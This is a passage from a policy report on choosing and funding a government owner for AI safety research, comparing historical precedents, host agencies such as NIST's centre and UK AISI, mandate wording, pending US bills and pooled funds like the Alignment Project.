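| Asteroids | NASA, at a committee's request | A target in law, then a dedicated office | $4 million a year until 2009, about $150 million in 2019 | About 40% found, against a target of 90% | Years without new money or enough staff |
| Nanotechnology | Each agency for its own field | A coordinating group | About $38 million in 2006, $90 million in 2010 | More papers, but substantial progress on 1 of 20 indicators | Nobody could set priorities |
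| Nuclear power | A commission that also promoted reactors | A regulator with its own research office | Fell by more than half after the early 1980s | Evidence about small leaks and human error | The regulator was slow to use it |
| Vehicle emissions | The EPA and carmakers separately | A jointly funded institute | Roughly $10 million a year | Independent checks of disputed studies | Narrow scope and two main sponsors |
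| Biodefence | Several departments | Strategies, committees and a White House office | Several billion dollars a year after 2001 | Treatments for known threats | Leadership changed with each administration |

Spending on nanotechnology and biodefence rose while responsibility for each field was divided. This counts against the simplest argument for naming an owner, which is that shared research will otherwise get no money. But neither field had anyone who could choose between projects and pay for things that every agency needed, such as reference materials. AI safety research could have the same problem if Congress gave six agencies more money and each spent it on its own sector.

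The asteroid case shows that a duty may achieve little without an appropriation. NASA's budget barely moved for nearly four years after Congress set the 2005 target. The target was still useful because auditors, astronomers and Congress could measure NASA's results against it. In nanotechnology, by contrast, reviewers had to write their own indicators before they could say whether the research was on course. If Congress told CAISSI to publish a general test for AI agents by a set date but provided no money, CAISSI would probably make as little progress as NASA did in its early years, though everyone could see that the test was late.

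The owner's other duties also matter. The Atomic Energy Commission and the nanotechnology initiative both had to promote the technology whose dangers they were studying. NASA had no such conflict and still tried to delay the asteroid telescope in favour of other missions. Separating research from promotion removes one reason to neglect the research, but even a separate budget line needs someone to defend it. The institute's joint funding and the nuclear research office's place inside a regulator are two ways to provide that defence.

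This evidence is weaker than a controlled study would provide. The five fields are not a random sample. Each is well documented because people worried about it enough to commission reviews, so the sample probably leaves out fields where an owner worked quietly and well, and fields where nobody noticed the gap. Five cases are also too few to separate the effect of a legal duty from that of money, staff or a determined director.

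Public shocks make it even harder to tell whether naming an owner made a difference. The anthrax letters, Three Mile Island and the Chelyabinsk meteor all came before large increases in attention or spending, which might have happened whoever was in charge. Nanotechnology had no comparable disaster, and Congress changed its organisation the least. Disasters may therefore lead governments both to name owners and to spend more. The rise in NASA's asteroid budget before 2013 is some evidence against this, but it came with a new president who had his own plans for asteroids.

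AI also changes much faster than the subjects of these cases. Astronomers can predict the paths of many asteroids for the next century, and a nuclear reactor may run for 40 years or more. The institute's team could spend three years on the particle studies because the data would still matter when they finished. AI developers release new models every few months, so a three-year study of one agent's behaviour would describe a product that few people still used. General methods would stay useful longer than results about particular models, which is one reason to make developing them the owner's main task.

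Private companies build the most capable AI systems and decide who may examine them, whereas astronomers need no one's permission to look for asteroids. The nuclear regulator can refuse a licence to a company that withholds safety information, and the carmakers who founded the institute needed the EPA's approval to sell their cars, but CAISSI has no such power over AI companies.

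## Choosing a home: the main designs compared

Whoever owns AI safety research will depend on a host organisation for money, staff and permission to publish. The host could be a standards agency, a ministry, a regulator, an independent agency, a research funder, a national laboratory, an intelligence agency or an official at the centre of government. None offers everything, so it helps to decide what matters before comparing them.

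### What to look for in a host

| Criterion | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Fit with the host's mission | Would the host want to do this research if nobody told it to? |
| Access to models | Can staff test a model before release, by law or only by agreement? |
| Independence | Could a minister or a company stop an awkward study? |
| Freedom to publish | Who has to approve a report before it comes out? |
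| Ability to hire | Can the host pay specialists more than normal government salaries? |
| Control of money | Does the research director decide how to spend the budget? |
| Speed of creation | Would it take months or years to start work? |
| Difficulty of abolition | Would closing it take a new law or only a minister's decision? |

The host's mission matters because, as Biber described, agencies can neglect work that competes with their main job. Hiring has become harder as companies recruit more researchers. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rather than academia rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022.

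Some of the criteria conflict, because a team that ministers can create quickly is usually one they can also close quickly. The British government announced an AI taskforce in spring 2023 and by November had turned it into the institute now called UK AISI. ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research, needed an act of Parliament and took almost two years to go from a bill to a working organisation. But the act prevents ministers from dissolving ARIA for its first ten years.

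Access can also conflict with independence. A body that tests models only by agreement with a developer may lose access to the next model if it publishes something the developer dislikes. A legal right to test removes that risk, but if the body can also fine the developer, the company's engineers may be more careful about what they tell its staff.

### Seven hosts that could do or fund the research

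CAISI is a centre inside NIST, a standards agency. NIST's job is measurement, and finding out how often an AI agent goes outside its scope is a measurement problem. Companies may also find it easier to cooperate with NIST because it can't punish them. The main weakness of this design is that the government can interfere without changing any law, as White House officials did when they asked the centre to stop issuing public reports.

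UK AISI is a directorate of a ministry. A directorate is quick to set up. Ministers can approve higher pay for scarce specialists and hear about a dangerous result the same day, but they can also redirect the work whenever they like. Between February 2025 and July 2026, they changed the institute's name, its focus and its department.

A research office inside a regulator can have a legal right to the information it needs, as the nuclear research office that Congress created in 1974 does. If its researchers find a fault, their colleagues can require companies to fix it. An AI version would need an AI regulator, and the United States does not have one. The office may also spend most of its time on research for the regulator's upcoming decisions, leaving little for general methods.

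The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other accidents, is an independent statutory agency. Congress took it out of the Transportation Department in the 1970s because it might have to criticise the department's regulators. It can't order anyone to act on its findings, but it publishes them, and the transportation secretary has to reply to its recommendations within 90 days. A similar rule could stop other departments from ignoring an AI agency's tests. However, independent agencies take a long time to create, and their legal independence has limits. In May 2025, President Trump removed a board member, although the law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

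A research funder can start a dedicated programme, as NSF did with Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. University researchers can usually publish without a minister's approval, and several teams can try different methods at once. But these researchers rarely get access to models before release, and nobody has to maintain a test after the grant ends.

A national laboratory can offer long-term staff, powerful computers and security clearances. Many US national laboratories are federally funded research and development centres, which are privately run but work for a government sponsor under long-term agreements. These centres can see sensitive government and company data that ordinary contractors can't, and in return they are barred from competing with companies for ordinary work. They can also pay more than the civil service.

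The Software Engineering Institute, a Carnegie Mellon University centre sponsored by the Defense Department, set up a computer emergency team in 1988 after a self-copying program disrupted the early internet. When somebody reports a software flaw, the team tells the manufacturer and normally publishes the flaw 45 days later, even if there is no fix. A similar deadline could work for faults in AI agents. The weakness of this design is that the sponsor chooses and pays for most of the work, so a centre sponsored by the Defense Department might focus on military agents rather than those used by banks.

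An intelligence or defence agency, such as the NSA with its AI Security Center, knows how real attackers behave and has a large budget. But it also has a conflict of interest, because an agency that breaks into foreign computers may want to keep a weakness in AI agents secret so it can exploit it. Britain has reduced this secrecy by giving its signals intelligence agency a public-facing branch, the NCSC. The NCSC publishes a lot of security advice, but outsiders still can't check what it leaves out.

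### How much power a coordinator has over budgets

A central coordinator usually does no research, so the design works only if the coordinator can influence what other agencies spend. US officials vary widely in their power to do this.

| Official | Power over other agencies' budgets |
|---|---|
| Director of OSTP | Advises on research priorities |
| National Cyber Director | Reviews proposals and advises whether they fit the national strategy |
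| Director of National Drug Control Policy | Tells agencies what to request, certifies the result and approves large shifts of money |
| Director of National Intelligence | Decides on a single budget for the National Intelligence Program |

The last of these is the strongest. The U.S. Code requires the intelligence director to "develop and determine" the programme's budget after receiving proposals from the agencies. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, holds this power, but it covers intelligence, not the research budgets of NIST or NSF.

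### How the drug policy office certifies budgets

Congress created the Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) in 1988 because many agencies dealt with drugs and nobody directed them. Its director, often called the drug czar, writes a national strategy and checks whether agencies have asked for enough money to carry it out. The U.S. Code's *Appointment and duties of Director and Deputy Directors* sets out the process.

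By 1 July each year, the director sends agencies recommendations for the next five budget years. Each agency sends its draft drug budget to the director and its own superiors at the same time, before the White House budget office sees it. If an activity also has other purposes, the agency has to show how it calculated the drug share.

If the director thinks a request is too small, the office lists the amounts and projects that would make it adequate. The agency must then include them in its request to the White House budget office and attach a statement explaining how the change would affect its other work, and Congress gets a copy. Finally, the director certifies the agency's budget, or decertifies it if they consider it too small for the strategy, and tells Congress the decision.

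The director keeps some power after Congress has provided the money. An agency needs the director's approval before it asks Congress to move more than $5 million, or more than 10% of a programme. If the director doesn't answer within 30 days, the request counts as approved. If the director refuses, the agency can appeal to the President. The director can also use a fund control notice to direct when an agency spends its drug money and on what, as long as the notice doesn't contradict an appropriation or another law. An official who ignores a notice risks suspension or dismissal.

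The director can move money from one agency to another only if both agency heads agree, and a transfer can't exceed 3% of the giving agency's drug control funding. If Congress gave an AI safety coordinator the same power over AI research funding, the coordinator could move up to about $26.7 million from NSF, which is 3% of its $890.1 million for 2025. That is more than four times the highest cost estimate for the ten-person agent-testing team, but NSF's director could refuse the transfer.

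The process's main weakness is that certification covers only the agencies' budget requests. The White House budget office can still cut a request, the President can approve the cut, and Congress can appropriate a different amount.

### Did certification change spending?

The best evidence is an old report, GAO's *Drug Control* (1999), which examined how the office reviewed the budget for the 1999 financial year. The office checked 14 budgets, which contained about 93% of the proposed drug control funding, and certified 13 of them. GAO followed four agencies in detail.

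| Agency | 1998 funding ($ million) | First draft for 1999 ($ million) | President's request for 1999 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Enforcement Administration | About 1,200 | About 1,400 | About 1,250 |
| Customs Service | 606 | 844 | 673 |
| Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration | About 1,300 | About 1,650 | About 1,360 |
| Defense Department | 848 | 809 | 883 |

Three of the four ended up with less than they first asked for, though all four had asked for more than the previous year's funding. According to GAO, certification did not raise the proposed budgets of three of the four.

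The Defense Department was the only one whose budget the office refused to certify. The office wanted another $141 million for four projects. The defence secretary replied that the amounts were excessive and that some of the spending needed legal authority the department didn't have. By law, departments were supposed to follow the office's recommendations, but the office still had to appeal to the White House budget office and the President. The request then rose from $809 million to $883 million, an increase of $74 million, or just over half of what the office had wanted.

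The threat of decertification also had some effect on the agency that pays for drug treatment. The office drafted a letter refusing to certify the agency's budget and asked for at least $450 million more. The health department added about $192 million, and the office certified the budget. The White House budget office kept the new treatment money but cut other prevention and treatment funding to $75.6 million below its 1998 level. It also removed every increase for mental health programmes. A coordinator for AI safety could have the same problem if an agency paid for the agent test by cutting its other safety research.

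At Customs, the office certified a request that was $71 million lower than the first draft, then appealed for another $160.4 million. The White House budget office cut the total further but added $29 million for border security. In December 1997, the office asked for an extra $719 million for its priorities across all agencies. The President set aside $100 million for agencies to receive on the office's recommendation.

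Congress later increased all four agencies' drug budgets. It provided $816 million more for drug control as a whole than the President had requested, but the total included about $844 million of emergency money. Without that, Congress would have provided slightly less than the request.

The audit covers four agencies in one year, under an earlier version of the law. It also can't show what agencies would have requested without the review. An agency that expects the drug office to object may put more money in its first draft, and the audit would not count that as an effect of certification. The audit could also overstate the effect, because an agency may ask for a lot in the summer knowing that its department will cut the request in the autumn.

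Later evidence is mixed. *The Continued Standstill in Reducing Illicit Drug Use* (2009), by the consultancy Carnevale Associates, argued that for eight years the office had failed to match the drug budget to its own goals for reducing demand. It blamed this for the lack of progress in reducing drug use, although drug use depends on many other things. But *Office of National Drug Control Policy and Its Role* (Sacco and Finklea, 2021) reports that about two-thirds of the 1999 drug budget went to reducing supply, and that by 2021 reducing supply and reducing demand received similar amounts. It links this shift to a wider change in attitudes, as many people had come to see drug use as a health problem as well as a crime. The office may have helped, but it's hard to separate its influence from that change.

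Certification also depends on reliable numbers and a working office. Murphy's RAND study, *Improving Anti-Drug Budgeting*, found that agencies calculated their drug spending in different ways, some of them problematic. The office published no strategy in 2017 or 2018, so it had no current one to compare budgets with. Sacco and Finklea note that the director also lost a seat in the Cabinet in 2009. Without one, a director will probably find it harder to win an argument with the defence secretary.

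A coordinator with these powers is expensive. ONDCP (2026) requested $21.785 million and 72 full-time posts to run the office in 2027. That budget is about twice CAISSI's annual funding, and an AI version of the office would spend it reviewing other agencies' research rather than doing its own.

### The National Cyber Director's weaker power

Congress created the position of National Cyber Director in January 2021. Under the U.S. Code section *National Cyber Director*, the director reviews agencies' budget proposals and advises agency heads whether the proposals fit the national cyber strategy. The director can't decertify a budget or require an agency to request more, and the law leaves agency heads' authority unchanged, so agencies can in effect disregard the advice.

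The director's office has tried to gain influence by working with the White House budget office, which agencies find harder to ignore. In 2024 the two offices published a joint list of cyber priorities for agencies' 2026 budgets. They could review each agency's plans and send back any that worried them. Matishak (2025), in *‘We have to prioritize cybersecurity’ within federal budgets, outgoing cyber czar says*, reports that the departing director, Harry Coker, thought this was not enough and said, "We need to give budget direction."

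Ma and Montgomery (2025) agree. Their *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* lists "weak statutory authorities" among the problems that threaten US cyber security, and its first recommendation is to strengthen the director's office. According to ExecutiveGov, they want the office to have authority over budgets, regulations and incident response as well as policy. Neither their project nor Coker is neutral, because the project continues the work of the commission that proposed the office, and Coker had run the office. There is also little public evidence about whether the director's advice has changed any agency's spending.

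The drug office's experience suggests that certification would help the cyber director, though perhaps less than supporters hope. Certification gives the director a formal way to challenge an agency, but the President and the White House budget office still decide the outcome.

### Britain's lead government departments

The British government assigns each serious emergency risk to a lead department, usually the one that already deals with the subject. The environment department leads on flooding, the health department on pandemics and the energy department on power cuts. The lead department assesses the risk, plans for it and directs the government's response. The Cabinet Office keeps the list of assignments, settles disputes about who should lead and coordinates the response to the largest emergencies.

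This system is cheap and makes it clear whom to ask about each risk. If an AI agent disrupted a power network, for example, the energy department would lead. But if the same model also disrupted hospitals and bank payments, three departments would have a claim to lead, and none would have a particular reason to study the fault behind all three disruptions.

The assignment also comes with no money, so the department has to fund the work from its existing budget. The health department had a clear duty to prepare for a pandemic, but when Covid-19 arrived, the government had not finished many of the improvements recommended after a 2016 pandemic exercise, partly because staff had moved to planning for a no-deal Brexit. In July 2024, the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19 recommended abolishing the lead department system for emergencies that affect the whole country and putting the Cabinet Office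 in charge of preparing for them. The government agreed to strengthen the Cabinet Office's role but kept lead departments.

UK AISI has been part of the Cabinet Office since July, so Britain's main AI testers are now in the same department as its emergency planning coordinators. This could help with a fault in AI agents that affects several sectors. But the Cabinet Office doesn't control other departments' budgets, which they negotiate with the Treasury.

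### Who has proposed which design

Recent US proposals differ mainly in whether they would build on NIST, use the research funders or give the job to the Energy Department.

*Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), a submission by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, favours strong leadership from the White House and senior AI officers in each agency, on the grounds that gaps in leadership had led agencies to carry out earlier presidential orders on AI inconsistently. It also asks for steady funding, staff and computing so that NIST can measure and evaluate models. This design would combine a coordinator with a standards agency, but the submission does not propose giving the coordinator power over budgets.

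The House bill to give CAISSI a statutory basis also builds on NIST. A statute would make the centre harder to close, though it wouldn't by itself provide more money or access to models.

Kraprayoon would have two research funders, DARPA and NSF, jointly lead a consortium of government, companies and universities, because much of the expertise is now outside government laboratories. Companies would provide models and computing credits, and in return would get early access to the results and keep the commercial rights. Kraprayoon also proposes a fellowship, costing about $40 million a year, to bring researchers into government for fixed terms to manage small, fast grants.

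The consortium would handle the problem of access well, since companies would get something useful for sharing their models. Its weakness is that DARPA and NSF would both lead it, so each could blame the other if the agent test were late. The government would also receive rights to use the results "for government purposes", and it isn't clear that these would cover a private auditor who wanted to use the test.

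Taufer and colleagues want the science agencies to get more money for basic AI research, including research on aligning models with people's values. They argue that nobody can predict where the next breakthrough will come from, so the government should support many approaches. They also want Congress to fund two programmes that would give researchers computing power, one run by the Energy Department. They point out that outsiders need the computing power to check companies' models, and that companies have little reason to help potential competitors. Most of Taufer's group work at universities that would receive the grants, and NSF supported their paper. They don't propose a single owner for safety research, and a wide range of grants would be a poor way to get one test finished and maintained.

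Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stronger version of the national laboratory design in September 2025. Their bill would create an AI evaluation programme in the Energy Department and require developers to take part before releasing their most advanced systems. A company that refused could face fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would collect evidence on dangers such as loss of control, which Congress could use to design permanent rules. The bill would do more than the other proposals to solve the problem of access, but it would also make the department partly a regulator.

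The White House's AI Action Plan would combine two designs, splitting most of the work between a research funder (DARPA) and a centre inside a standards agency (CAISI).

### Choosing a home for the agent test

The table below rates each design as a home for the general method of testing whether an agent stays within its scope. The ratings are judgments, and they favour designs that don't exist yet for AI, because a new law can provide on paper what an actual organisation has failed to get.

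| Design | Fit | Access | Independence | Publishing | Hiring | Money | Speed | Hard to abolish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards agency (CAISSI) | Strong | Fair | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Ministry directorate (UK AISI) | Strong | Fair | Weak | Fair | Strong | Fair | Strong | Weak |
| Regulator's research office | Fair | Strong | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weak | Strong |
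| Independent statutory agency | Strong | Fair | Strong | Strong | Fair | Fair | Weak | Strong |
| Research funder's programme | Fair | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong | Fair | Strong | Weak |
| National laboratory | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Strong | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Intelligence or defence agency | Weak | Fair | Weak | Weak | Fair | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Coordinator with budget certification | Weak | Weak | Weak | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weak | Fair |

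Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because speed can't make up for a lack of models to test. The agent test needs an owner whose staff have new agents to try it on and whose method regulators and companies can read. A funder's programme fails the first requirement, and an intelligence agency fails the second. A coordinator could help to pay for the test but would need someone else to build it.

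Among the remaining designs, the choice depends on how long the government can wait. An independent agency looks best if Congress has two or three years to set it up, especially if the law gives it the right to test models. If regulators need a method next year, CAISI is more realistic because it already has staff and agreements with developers, but Congress would then have to address its weak protection against political interference. In Britain, UK AISI is the obvious home for the test, and the main risk is that ministers will give it more urgent work.

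If access to classified information matters most, an Energy Department laboratory becomes the best choice because it has cleared staff and secure computers. Such access could matter because a realistic test of the energy agent might need an exact copy of a power network's controls, which would also show an attacker where to strike. The NSA becomes a serious candidate too, and UK AISI does well because it is part of government and can work with the NCSC. Universities could still work on the statistics, which don't need to be secret.

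Putting the whole test in a secure laboratory would keep the method from the banks and hospitals in the earlier examples, which need it too. The laboratory could instead run the secret trials while NIST published the general method and a summary of the results. One of them would have to be responsible for finishing the whole test, or they could end up like the two leaders of the proposed consortium. Some secrecy would be useful anyway, since developers could train their agents to pass any test whose exact tasks were public.

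If public trust matters most, the independent agency comes first and the intelligence agency last. A secret test is unlikely to reassure people who doubt a company's safety claims. A funder's programme also does better on trust, because several universities could repeat one another's work. The Health Effects Institute's rules for reviewing and publishing studies would help any of these hosts. A more direct sign of an existing host's independence is whether it has ever published a result that embarrassed its own minister or a company whose models it needed.

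## Writing the mandate and securing the money

An agency can neglect shared research for years without breaking any rule if nobody has written down what it must produce. After choosing a host, a legislature has to define the duty clearly enough that outsiders can tell whether the host has fulfilled it. It also has to provide money that the host can't quietly spend on something else.

The closest thing to such a mandate in the United States is the House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. This bill, called the CAISSI bill below, would establish CAISSI by law as a centre inside NIST and authorise $20 million a year for it. Its wording shows which clauses a mandate needs and how each can go wrong.

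### Verbs that someone can fail to carry out

Under the CAISSI bill, the director must "support" NIST's laboratories in developing standards for testing frontier systems. If there were still no standard test for AI agents after three years, nobody would have broken the law. The director could list the meetings that staff attended as evidence of support, and the laboratories could reply that the bill gave them no deadline.

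"Coordinate" has the same problem, because an agency can coordinate by holding meetings that lead to nothing. The table shows the least an agency could do to comply with each wording.

| Wording of the duty | The least that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Support the development of agent tests | Lend a laboratory one engineer for a week |
| Coordinate agencies' work on agent tests | Chair a meeting twice a year |
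| Seek to reduce the risk from agents | Make an attempt |
| Conduct evaluations of agents | Evaluate two agents, by any method |
| Develop, publish and maintain a general test by a set date | Have a usable test in print by that date |

The CAISSI bill also uses some stronger verbs: the centre would have to "conduct" evaluations and "carry out" a programme of measurement research on what AI systems can and can't do. But the director would choose the topics, and the only firm deadline for the centre's technical work is 180 days to define which systems count as frontier. The drafters could also have set a deadline for a test.

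Strict wording in a mandate suits some research better than others. Congress can reasonably order an agency to publish the best available agent test, with its known weaknesses, by a certain date. But it can't order a discovery, so for exploratory work, such as finding a new way to build safer systems, a fairer duty is to run a programme of a stated size and publish the results, including the failures.

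### Boundaries, outsiders and access

A boundary clause divides the work between the owner and other bodies. The CAISSI bill requires the director to consult the White House science office, three departments and the intelligence agencies, and to avoid "unnecessary duplication" with NIST's other AI work, but these requirements don't settle who does what. A better clause for the agent test would assign sector regulators to define the scope for each use, assign the owner to develop the method, and name someone to settle disputes within a month.

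The owner also needs authority to pay outsiders. A US agency can generally sign contracts for things it needs, but it can give research grants only if a law allows it. NIST already has that power, so the centre could make grants even though the CAISSI bill doesn't mention them. But a director with a tight budget would probably pay the centre's own staff first. A mandate can prevent this by reserving a share of the money for outside researchers. That share would also pay for a second team to check the first team's work.

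Access to models would remain voluntary under the CAISSI bill. Developers could sign agreements with the centre, which could not publish the information they share without their consent. No US government body could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. These protections should make companies more willing to cooperate, but a developer could argue that a bad test result counts as information it provided, since the centre needed its model to run the test. A sentence added to the bill could exclude the centre's own results from the protections.

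### Publication, the director and reports to Congress

The CAISSI bill's "Optional publication" clause lets the director release an evaluation or keep it private. The director could therefore agree to a White House request to stop publishing, like the one in 2026, and still comply with the bill. A duty to publish works better if it has a narrow exception for material that would help an attacker, and the director has to tell Congress each time they use the exception.

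The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term. A fixed term makes it harder to dismiss a director quietly, but it doesn't guarantee they will stay. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer from that post in August 2025, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. A mandate should therefore also require written reasons for a dismissal and set a deadline for filling the vacancy.

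Each year, the Commerce Secretary would have to send Congress a report on the centre's budget, goals, measures of progress and staff shortages. The report would be due within 90 days of the President's budget, early enough to influence that year's spending bills. But the Secretary would not have to say whether the centre had met the previous year's goals, and the report would go to the committees that write authorising laws, not to the appropriators who provide the money.

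The bill authorises funds through the 2032 financial year, but the centre's mandate would end sooner, five years after the bill becomes law. If the President signed it in January 2027, the centre would lose its statutory duty about four months into the 2032 financial year.

### The other bills, and where they stand

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, which would regulate developers. A company with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and hire an auditor every year. A company with revenue above $5 billion that spent at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it access to records,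 staff and systems.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and issue the licences, but the bill creates the post only in a line in its list of definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for authorising no appropriation and giving the new office no special hiring powers, although several sets of rules would be due within 180 days. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists no research funding either. Their earlier draft, however, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISSI from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

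The FRONTIER Act would increase demand for safety tests without paying anyone to develop them. Each verification organisation would propose its own methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were good enough. A general agent test would help both the organisations and the Under Secretary, but the Act wouldn't require either to produce one.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could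 release the model if the government missed the deadline. If the NSA had too few staff to finish a review in time, a developer could therefore release a dangerous model. The reviews also would not cover an ordinary payments agent that acts outside its scope.

| | CAISSI bill | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | CAISSI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | Commerce for the rules, the NSA for reviews |
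| Access to models | The centre, by agreement | Private auditors and verifiers, by law | The NSA, by law |
| Research | A measurement programme | None | None reported |
| Money | $20 million a year authorised | Fees to cover the cost of registration | None reported |
| Progress | Through the House science committee | With the energy and commerce committee, and the science committee | With the energy and commerce committee, and the intelligence committee |

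Of the three, only the CAISSI bill authorises money for research, and Congress would still have to appropriate it. The other two assign testing or oversight. A Senate bill would do more for outside researchers because it includes prizes for reaching priority research goals, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). But researchers would receive a prize only after succeeding, so a small university team would need other money to start.

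None of the four had become law by early December 2026, and any that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January will expire. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped to combine several AI bills for a December vote. Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require audits of AI systems that help build new models.

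The new Congress may be more generous to CAISSI. Roll Call reported that Obernolte proposed raising its authorisation to $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 experts on special pay. Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair the science committee, said she would have supported the $100 million, according to FedScoop.

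President Trump could still veto a separate AI bill. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants much stronger AI regulation, suggests putting money for CAISSI into a spending bill or the annual defence bill, which a president can't easily refuse. The 2020 AI law that the CAISSI bill would amend passed the same way, as part of a defence bill that Congress enacted over President Trump's veto.

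### Floors and ceilings

Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports that NIST's 2026 wording required "no less than" $55 million for AI research (a floor) and allowed "up to" $10 million of that for the centre (a ceiling). It therefore guaranteed at least $45 million for NIST's other AI work but nothing for the centre.

A funding floor can also fail if an agency moves existing projects under the protected heading and reports that it has met the requirement. The heading may also cover the wrong work. For example, MeriTalk reported that a Senate proposal for 2027 would give at least $5 million to AI-enabled security testing for civilian agencies. That would help agencies find weaknesses in their systems, but it would not necessarily fund the development of a general agent test.

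NIST's 2026 funding floor was in a statement accompanying the law, which is generally less binding than the law itself. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft 2027 bill (2026) includes a floor in its own text, reserving "not less than $16,400,000" for enforcing trade duties on Chinese goods. Congress could protect funding for agent testing with a similar sentence.

A dollar amount is useful even in an accompanying statement. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* treats any item with a dollar amount as a separate activity, which agencies must show in a spending plan within 45 days. NIST's appropriators had a similar rule for 2026, and agencies needed the committees' approval to cut a listed activity. Agent testing would probably not get this protection if the statement praised it without giving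 an amount.

### Multi-year money, fixed shares and levies

Most appropriations last one year, which makes it risky to hire a research team. Congress can give an agency longer to commit the money. The same Senate draft, for example, would provide $590 million for a trade agency in 2027 and give it until September 2028 to commit $102 million of that. Multi-year money helps a laboratory get through a gap between spending laws, and makes it harder for an administration to withhold funds until they expire. But the money still has to cover both years, and Congress can take back what hasn't been committed. Large unspent balances also make a programme look as if it doesn't need more money.

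If safety research received a fixed share of AI research budgets, its funding would grow as they grew. US agencies already have a rule like this for small businesses. For 2026, appropriators told NASA to keep spending at least 3.2% of its outside research budget on small businesses, even though the law behind the programme had lapsed. In 2025, a 1% share for AI safety would have been about $42 million of the $4.2 billion that agencies reported for all AI research.

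That might not fund much shared research. NIH would have had to spend nearly $13 million on safety, but all of that could have gone to medical AI. NIST's share would have been only about $0.6 million. Agencies could also meet the target by relabelling existing projects. A better rule would send part of each agency's share to the owner of the shared work, but each agency would then have to give up some of its money to fund research that others would use.

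Fees and levies would make developers pay. Fees under the FRONTIER Act would cover only the cost of registering developers, but a research levy could use the bill's definition of AI development spending. If six developers each spent $10 billion over three years, a levy of 0.1% would raise $20 million a year, as much as the CAISSI bill authorises. Revenue from the levy would rise with developers' spending.

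A levy also has practical problems. Companies would try to classify spending as something other than AI development, and the money would shrink if the industry did. A charge for research that benefits everyone may legally count as a tax, which would involve another congressional committee. Congress would also have to let the agency use the money, because fees normally go to the Treasury. The Senate draft lets the trade agency keep $12 million of its fees. As with the nuclear regulator, companies that pay for the owner would have a reason to lobby for a smaller budget.

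### Transfers between agencies

Agencies can also move money to the owner. Under the Economy Act, for instance, NSF could pay CAISSI to build realistic workplaces where university researchers could test agents. Such a transfer is quicker than creating a new programme, but NSF could stop paying the next year.

A transfer moves money between budget accounts and must be authorized by law. Moving money within one account, called reprogramming, is usually easier. If agent testing depended on transfers, Congress would need to set the amount, the date and the account the money comes from in advance. Otherwise CAISSI would have to negotiate every year with agencies that have their own priorities.

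### A pooled fund: the Alignment Project

UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, the best current example of a pooled fund for AI safety. The fund started in July 2025 with more than £15 million and had over £27 million by February 2026. It offers grants of up to £1 million for research on making AI systems follow human goals and remain responsive to oversight. Researchers can also get computing power and advice from UK AISI's scientists, and some funders offer venture capital to companies working on alignment, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

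| Kind of partner | At the launch | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies and research organisations | UKRI, ARIA, Canada's AI Safety Institute, CIFAR | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Charities and private investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy, Sympatico Ventures |

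OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, about a fifth of the February total and nearly half of the increase since the launch. The government has not published most of the other partners' contributions. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits, but it isn't clear whether the original £15 million included them. If it did, up to a third of it was not cash.

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries. The grants would average £450,000 if they used the whole £27 million, but the average is probably lower because a second round was due to open that summer. The announcement didn't list the projects or their results, and it is too early to judge the research.

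The pooled fund lets researchers apply once instead of approaching a dozen funders, and a small foundation can support alignment research without hiring experts to judge proposals. Governments can also pay for work in each other's countries. The fund grew by 80% in seven months, so a respected public body can evidently attract partners. But contributions are voluntary, and some donors may have moved money from other safety research, in which case the field gained less than £12 million.

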